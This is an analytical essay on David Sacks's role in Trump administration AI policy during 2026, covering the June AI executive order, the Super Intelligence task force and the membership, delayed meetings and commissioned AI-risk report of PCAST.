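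Calling the length of a voluntary review decisive is also odd, since a company that could not spare 90 days was free to refuse. Sacks would presumably answer that few companies would feel free to refuse the White House. That is a fair worry, but it also applies to a 30-day review.

#### How much credit Sacks deserves

Sacks shares the credit for the cancellation. Zuckerberg spoke with Trump during the same hours, and one of Axios's sources said the main reason for the delay was Trump's own dislike of regulation. Semafor, a news site, reported that the objections succeeded because officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office were sympathetic. Still, Trump had probably been willing to sign, since his staff had invited five companies on Wednesday to watch him do it. Sacks is the person most likely to have changed Trump's mind, but Zuckerberg might have done so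 without him.

The evidence for Sacks's influence is stronger on the 30-day period. Axios reported that he discussed the order with Trump and White House staff on Monday 1 June, and Trump approved it that night. Accounts of those talks do not mention Musk or Zuckerberg. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR, so Sacks did not get everything his side wanted. The industry was also divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favored voluntary vetting, so Sacks was not speaking for the two companies with the most obvious interest in the rules.

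Sacks also could not stop the order altogether. According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took the risks of frontier models seriously, was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed. Its supporters lost 60 days of review time but kept nearly everything else in the order.

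In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treated the result as a victory for accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. That seems right about the policy as a whole, but the accelerationists had won most of it before Sacks's phone call. On 6 May Hassett was talking about proof of safety before release, and by 19 May the draft gave the government no power to hold back a model. Little public evidence shows who brought about that change. If Sacks did, he had more influence than the story of the phone call suggests, but so far the only evidence for this is the one source's remark about the voluntary framework.

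### Licensing by another route

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without an agreed process, the government would still intervene on frontier models, but case by case and under pressure. Trump signed the order, but less than two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick intervened in this way by imposing export controls on Anthropic. The dispute led to the takedown of the company's Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could extend to other companies.

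This was close to what Sacks had told Trump he feared, and there is no sign that he prevented or softened it. Lutnick acted through export law, so the June order's ban on licensing did not stop him. As czar, Sacks would have had good reason to be in those discussions, but by then, Axios reported, he was "stepping back from day-to-day involvement", and the main figures in AI policy were Lutnick, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council.

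Baasch had worked with Sacks and Sriram Krishnan on overriding state AI laws, and was said to be carrying on their work. As an outside adviser, Sacks could talk to the president occasionally, but he needed people like Baasch on the staff to attend meetings and argue over wording. Krishnan was planning to leave by the end of June, so Sacks would have one fewer ally on the staff.

His main cause may have suffered too. Semafor reported in May that the White House had given OpenAI a "green light" to seek state AI rules, although in his December 2025 order Trump had threatened states that passed unwelcome ones.

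### September and the new czar

Senior officials met almost daily over the summer to plan possible AI safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). But in mid-September, Trump told a delighted audience at the *All-In* podcast's conference that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax", speaking by phone after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, paused a live interview to take his call. Basu (2026) noted in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that three days earlier, the podcast's hosts, including Sacks, had spent much of an episode presenting the alarm over AI as an organized campaign.

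Trump made the same claim about superintelligence on his social network, Truth Social. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown* reported that he also promised to create an "AI Force" and ruled out slowing development. On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, he said he would appoint an AI czar. In *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, Gold (2026) saw this as an attempt to repair the industry's image after several weeks of bad publicity.

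Sacks's circle had a candidate for the job in Chamath Palihapitiya, another *All-In* host. He was among the names in circulation, according to Basu, but he did not get it.

On 29 September Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House and promoted a new government AI tool (Huo, 2026, *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*). An executive order and the Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the White House and six frontier developers, came the same day. That weekend, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he called the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that would carry out the accord.

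Clayton will lead the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) added that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are members. The task force has 120 days, until late January 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It will consult groups including consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026).

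The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), wrote that Clayton "effectively becomes" the administration's AI czar, though his task force has a deadline and he must also run an intelligence office.

None of these reports describes Sacks as helping to create or run the task force. His known links to it are indirect. He is close to Vance, and the task force has asked PCAST for a report on risks.

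The content of the accord is stronger evidence that Sacks did not shape it. Under the plan, Clayton may let the industry set up its own organization to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Sacks had attacked a nearly identical idea in August, when he warned of a "FINRA for AI". This provision would be hard to explain if he had the final word on AI with Trump. The model would have been familiar to Clayton, who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA.

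Sacks has a better claim to having influenced Trump's rhetoric. Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe at the podcast's conference, days after Sacks and his co-hosts had done the same. But Trump has called many other things hoaxes without Sacks's influence, and in September he was also hearing from Huang and other executives who had a lot to lose from a slowdown. Sacks probably helped make dismissing these fears respectable around Trump over the previous two years, though that influence is almost impossible to measure.

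### Access to Trump and control of the process

Basu called Sacks "a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president". In December, The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* instead gave the leading role to Wiles. She had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, coordinating the departments and agencies that worked on AI policy. Her role would have begun in March or early April, about when Sacks left, whether the eight months are counted back from her departure or from the article.

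These descriptions are compatible because Sacks had access to the president but did not control the process. Wiles could decide which officials worked on a problem and when their proposals reached Trump, but Sacks could still phone Trump and tell him that a proposal was bad. He did so on 21 May without the staff's knowledge, which shows that he was no longer part of the process.

Both descriptions are also somewhat overstated. The two conversations in 2026 that reporters have dated, the call before the canceled signing and the discussion on 1 June, took place within two weeks of each other. Basu was writing in September, but his example of a decision that Sacks had changed was still the 90-day review. Sacks may well have spoken to Trump often over the summer in private calls that were never reported. He was also not the only person with access to Trump. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai,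 told Basu that Trump keeps "an open line of communication with tech leaders", and Huang's phone call is consistent with that.

Basu also wrote that Sacks was shaping AI policy as co-chair of PCAST. But the council seems to have played no part in the best-documented case, the June order, which Sacks helped to change by phone. The order does not mention PCAST. It requires the agencies carrying it out to consult the president's assistant for science and technology, Michael Kratsios, who is also the council's other co-chair.

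"Undisputed" seems too strong a word for Wiles in the first few months. In June Axios wrote that she had "not typically been involved in day-to-day AI policy", and it listed Lutnick and Bessent ahead of her among the people in charge. It did credit her with helping to reopen contact with Anthropic after Bessent raised concerns about what Mythos could do to banks. She had also written publicly on 6 May that the administration was not "picking winners and losers", as reported in Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Most likely, she began by settling disputes between departments and took on more of the work as those disputes multiplied.

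### After Wiles left

On 6 November Trump announced that Wiles would move to a different role, according to *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role* (Phillips, 2026). Her successor, Stephen Miller, soon began to remove people loyal to her, according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *Stephen Miller 'cleaning house' while Trump shames his latest casualty* (2026). *Stephen Miller’s Role in Official’s Sudden WH Exit Exposed* (Porter, 2026) reported that by 20 November Miller had pushed out Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, after a series of technical outages.

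The two departures damaged the arrangements in the June order more than Sacks's objections had. Under Section 3, the agencies that run the framework consult the chief of staff "through the National Cyber Director". Within two weeks, the people who had held both offices since the order began had left. The NSA and the Treasury can still do their part, but Cairncross's office had been one of the few in the White House with technical staff. It was already losing some of that staff in June, when he and Bessent were fighting over who should lead the response to new models.

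The "void" in The Information's headline could help Sacks. With nobody clearly in charge of AI policy, fewer people can prepare Trump for a late objection or change his mind afterwards, as his aides did in the last days of May. But Miller could also restrict access to the president more than Wiles did, and an outside adviser like Sacks would be among the first affected. There is no public evidence yet for either outcome, and Sacks does not appear to have taken over any of Wiles's work. Clayton's task force is the more obvious place for that work, and its members include Bessent, who wanted the May draft signed, but not Sacks.

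## The council's members, agenda and likely direction

Sacks has no seat on Clayton's task force, but he regained a formal part in the debate in October 2026, when the task force asked PCAST, which he co-chairs, for a report on AI risk. The council may well recommend what he already believes, as many people will expect, but his influence would be only one of several reasons.

### The first 13 members

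Trump's first appointees, with the positions that Taylor listed for them in March 2026, were:

| Member | Position | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | General partner, Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital |
| Sergey Brin | Former president, Alphabet (Google's parent company) | Internet search and AI |
| Safra Catz | Vice chair and former chief executive, Oracle | Business software and cloud computing |
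| Michael Dell | Chief executive, Dell Technologies | Computers and servers |
| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive, Oklo | Advanced nuclear power |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder, Coinbase; chief executive of a neurotechnology start-up | Crypto and neurotechnology |
| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman, Oracle | Business software and cloud computing |
| David Friedberg | Former chief executive, The Climate Corporation | Agricultural technology |
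| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | AI chips |
| John Martinis | Physicist, University of California, Santa Barbara | Quantum computing |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Fusion energy |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD | Chips |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Social media and AI |

Seven of the 13 members were running companies at the time, and two were from Oracle. Brin and Zuckerberg come from companies that build frontier models, but nobody on the council works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Friedberg co-hosts *All-In* with Sacks. Only Su and Dell had served on the council before, Su under Biden and Dell under George W. Bush.

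Of the 15 people who served on the council in Trump's first term, eight were university scientists, five were research heads or chief technology officers at companies, and two were chief executives. Martinis is the only university scientist on the current council. Taylor found much the same mix as in Trump's first term under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. Presidents have long appointed people from industry, but they usually chose heads of research rather than chief executives.

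Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist*, similarly compared Trump's list with Biden's council. Twenty of Biden's 30 members belonged to the National Academies, the country's main honorary societies for science, engineering and medicine, and 14 were women. Catz and Su are the only women on Trump's list.

These comparisons are a little unfair because they compare the first appointees with complete councils. In October 2019 Trump also started with a small group of seven, who had substantial experience in industrial research, AI and quantum information science, according to Thomas and Ambrose (2019). He later added academics. COSSA's *PCAST Holds First Meeting, Swears in New Members* reports that two of them, from the University of Kansas and Ohio State University, took their oaths at the council's first meeting.

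In March 2026 the White House again promised more members "in the near future". It does not appear to have announced any by early December, and its PCAST page, dated 26 October, still referred to the council's "first members". Even if Trump gave all nine open seats to university scientists, they would hold 10 of the 22 outside seats, a smaller share than in his first term.

### Executives as advisers

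The best argument for this council is that its members know things outside scientists cannot easily find out. A professor can test a frontier model once it is public, but Zuckerberg can ask his staff how Meta's unreleased models behave. Huang and Su know how many advanced chips the industry can make, and DeWitte knows what delays a nuclear plant. These are practical questions in AI policy that published research often answers late or not at all.

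Chief executives can also act on their own advice. If the council recommended that AI developers report certain security failures to the government, Zuckerberg could order Meta to start doing so, while a chief technology officer would need the chief executive's approval.

Critics doubt that the members have the right expertise. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said in a statement quoted by Rock-Torcivia: "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest." Her claim about credentials is too sweeping, because Martinis is a Nobel laureate, and Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

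The narrowness of the members' expertise is a more serious problem than its quality. Trump's order calls for members with "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation" (American Educational Research Association, *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, 2026). Yet none of the 13 is mainly a medical or education specialist, although the council's remit includes matters affecting the National Institutes of Health and the government's education research institute. Biden's White House, by contrast, advertised its council members' knowledge of subjects from ecology and immunology to social science.

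University scientists also have fewer other ways to reach the president than they did in 2019. At its first meeting that year, PCAST discussed working with the National Science Board, which oversaw the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. The Trump administration has since dissolved the board, as Eos noted in July 2026.

Jones's second charge, about conflicts of interest, is harder to answer. Google is defending itself in several federal competition cases, Meta faces regulatory proceedings, and Rock-Torcivia reports that Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Huang's position is particularly awkward because, if PCAST took up chip exports, he would be advising the president on a subject that senators from the president's own party wanted to question him about. In November the Senate Banking Committee asked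 him to appear on 3 December, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a week later, to answer questions about chip export controls. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened Lutnick with a subpoena, according to Pearl (2026), in *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Delay Nvidia Testimony*.

Members' interests can also affect what they leave out of their advice. In their February letter, Foushee and her colleagues pointed out that Google's founders developed the prototype of their search algorithm with NSF money. Brin, one of those founders, could explain to Trump from experience what the foundation is for. Trump's proposed budget for 2027 would cut the foundation's funding by 53 percent. A council with eight university scientists would very likely raise the cut without being asked. An executive whose company no longer needs grants, but needs the administration's goodwill in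 an antitrust case or an export decision, has less reason to bring it up.

### Workers or winning

On the day of the appointments, the co-chairs described the council's purpose differently. Kratsios wrote that it would look at what new technologies mean for "the American worker" and at how to keep the US in the lead. His wording nearly matched the official announcement quoted in MLex's *Trump announces members of Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). In the passage Taylor quoted, Sacks wrote that the council would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI and other technologies, and did not mention workers.

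The two purposes are compatible, since both men want American companies to stay ahead, but each purpose would lead to a different report. A serious study of AI and American workers would have to estimate how many jobs AI will eliminate, while a study of how to beat China could leave that question out. Sacks has mocked executives who predict mass job losses. Neither man listed topics or gave a date for any result.

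Rock-Torcivia wrote in March that the council's first recommendations were due within 90 days. Executive Order 14177 sets no such deadline, and the council had published no recommendations by the end of June.

### Eight months without a meeting

The American Institute of Physics newsletter *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026) listed PCAST's first meeting for Friday 6 November, more than seven months after the appointments. Trump's first-term council met within four weeks of his order. Biden's council first met on 28 and 29 September 2021, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, soon after he named its members.

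The administration then canceled the November meeting. An Energy Department spokesperson confirmed the cancellation on the day, according to *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (Sunil, 2026). The department's website briefly gave 13 November as the new date, but the department retracted that date by email. The White House did not comment on the reason for the cancellation, according to Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site.

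*White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) connected the decision with the midterm elections, which Democrats had won three days earlier. Sunil also mentioned that week's fall in technology shares. The White House may not have wanted a public meeting of technology billionaires while a leading House Democrat, Greg Casar, was calling for AI executives to testify under oath.

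But other explanations also fit. Susie Wiles had been coordinating AI policy, and Trump announced her move on the same Friday. Whoever posted the new date seems to have expected a one-week delay, which suggests that the decision to cancel the meeting came late or that the department and the White House had not agreed on it.

No PCAST meeting or report appears to have followed by early December. As of 4 December, the White House's page for OSTP news listed ten items from May to October 2026, and none was about a PCAST meeting or report. The council has not announced any working groups either. Members may have done more than is public, since the open-meetings law allows subcommittees to work in private.

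Trump could hear from several council members without a council meeting. Zuckerberg, Huang and Su attended his White House luncheon for technology leaders on 29 September, as a photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* shows. Nine days later he gave Brin, Huang and Su the National Medal of Science, according to AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 12, 2026* (2026). Executives who can speak to the president directly may not be eager to attend public advisory meetings.

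#### A report that was not the council's

In July 2026, the administration published a long report on science policy, *Science: A New Golden Age*, which Kratsios wrote as director of OSTP, not for PCAST. In it he recommends more support for individual scientists, less reliance on slow peer review, and national missions in fields such as AI, quantum computing, fusion and semiconductors. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* does not mention the council.

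Several of those missions match members' businesses. Mumgaard's company is trying to build a fusion plant, and Kratsios wants a commercial demonstration of fusion power by the mid-2030s. Since the council had not met, the most likely explanation is that the White House picked both the missions and the members to suit priorities it already had.

Kratsios also attached a memo on research priorities that he issued jointly with the White House budget director. Agencies had 90 days to submit plans for carrying out his recommendations, a kind of deadline that PCAST can't set. Kratsios produced the report without Sacks or the 13 members, though it covered much of what a science council might have been expected to advise on.

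### The report on AI risk

PCAST's one known assignment came from the Super Intelligence task force. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and agreed to commission a report from the council, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. She listed three subjects:

- **Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection.** This covers attacks that AI makes easier, on targets such as power grids and banks.
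- **Biosecurity and dual-use applications.** Dual-use technology has both harmless and harmful uses. A model that helps design a vaccine might also help someone design a pathogen.
- **Model control and accountability.** Here the council would have to consider whether developers can keep their systems under control, and who answers for the damage if they can't.

The council is better prepared to advise on cyberattacks than on biosecurity. Google, Oracle and Dell defend large computer systems every day, so the members from those companies should have useful advice on cyberattacks. The council has no obvious biosecurity expert. The members closest to biology are Friedberg, who worked in agricultural technology, and Ehrsam, who runs a neurotechnology company. PCAST could fill the gap by setting up a technical group of outside specialists, as the order allows.

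The task force has not published a separate deadline for the report. Its own 120-day deadline would fall around the end of January 2027 if the count began when Trump set up the task force, or on 12 February if it began with the charter. PCAST would have to finish well before then for the report to be useful. The task force has not said publicly which members will write the report, and no draft was public by early December.

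The canceled November meeting would have been the council's first chance to discuss its advice to the task force openly. A small group can draft the advice in private, but the full council would normally have to consider the draft at a meeting announced in advance. There is little time for this with the holidays in between.

Meanwhile, the task force met on 12 November and discussed AI-powered cyberattacks, including how to get infrastructure companies to share details of an attack without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). This is part of the first subject the task force had given PCAST. If the council's report comes late, Clayton and his colleagues may already have made up their minds.

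### From Sacks's views to the council's advice

The case for expecting PCAST to adopt Sacks's positions rests on four premises:

1. The co-chairs shape what the council studies and recommends.
2. Sacks's views are settled.
3. The other members share them.
4. The president wants this kind of advice.

#### Control of the agenda

Kratsios has the same rank as Sacks, but he also has OSTP's staff. That matters because chief executives rarely draft reports themselves. If OSTP's staff draft them, they will be working for Kratsios.

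On AI, however, the two co-chairs are allies. Trump had them jointly write the recommendation to Congress on overriding state AI laws, and there is no public sign that they disagreed about it. Kratsios is therefore more likely to influence which subjects the council studies, such as fusion or quantum computing, than to make it friendlier to AI regulation.

As far as outsiders can tell, neither of them initiated the risk report. Sacks calls fear of AI a "panic" and is unlikely to have chosen AI risk as the council's first project. But as co-chair he can still influence the report's findings, and it could conclude that most of the risks are manageable without new rules.

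#### How settled his views are

This premise is mostly true, but Sacks is more flexible about details than about principles. He accepted the 30-day review in June, and in October he was open to parts of Anthropic's draft bill for true frontier companies. So he might sign a report recommending some safety measures for a handful of developers.

#### What the members want

Few of the 13 are likely to ask for a federal AI regulator. Most would gain from faster construction of data centers and power plants, and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump in the hours before the president called off the May signing. Sacks therefore probably has majority support on general questions.

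The members' interests differ over specific rules. If the council considered safety requirements for only the few companies that spend the most on training models, the start-ups that Andreessen's firm invests in would be exempt. Google and Meta, which are also represented on the council, would have to comply, and they might prefer either no rules or rules that applied to everyone. Sacks has complained that big companies use regulation against small ones, which would put him on Andreessen's side.

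Chip exports could also divide the members. Huang and Su want to sell chips to as many countries as possible. Companies that buy large numbers of chips, such as Meta and Oracle, may prefer that Nvidia serve American customers first when supplies are short. DeWitte and Mumgaard have no obvious stake in either dispute, and a PCAST report on electricity would help them more than one on state AI laws. A divided council usually produces vaguer reports.

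#### What the president wants

Deborah Stine, who worked on Obama's council, told *Science* that "PCASTs typically reflect the priorities of the president who appoints them" (quoted by Rock-Torcivia). Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and the task force is partly meant to prevent overregulation, judging by the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Trump would therefore probably like the council to advise against mandatory rules, and Stine's remark suggests that it is likely to do so.

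If the president wants light regulation and has appointed executives who want it too, the council would probably recommend it under almost any co-chair, which makes Sacks less important. The president may also want agreeable advice without wanting it given in public. The White House let the council go seven months without a meeting and then canceled the first one.

#### The likely result

The council will most likely recommend voluntary measures on AI risk: more testing by developers, more sharing of information about cyberattacks, and government help with both. It will probably oppose licensing. Trump's June order and the September accord already point this way, so one could infer little about Sacks's influence from a report with this advice.

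The timing of a PCAST report on "model control and accountability" could matter more, because it would come out at about the time Democrats take control of Congress in January. Sunil reported that they plan to introduce bills requiring independent tests of advanced AI and clarifying when companies are liable for harm. The administration could use the report as a counterproposal carrying the names of some of the best-known people in technology.

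PCAST's advice on whether to create an industry standards body would be a better test of Sacks's influence. The September accord leaves room for such a body, which Sacks opposes. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that self-regulation can work if the government and other affected groups take part. If PCAST advised against a standards body, it would be siding with Sacks, while the White House has so far leaned the other way. An endorsement would mean that Sacks had failed to persuade the council he co-chairs.
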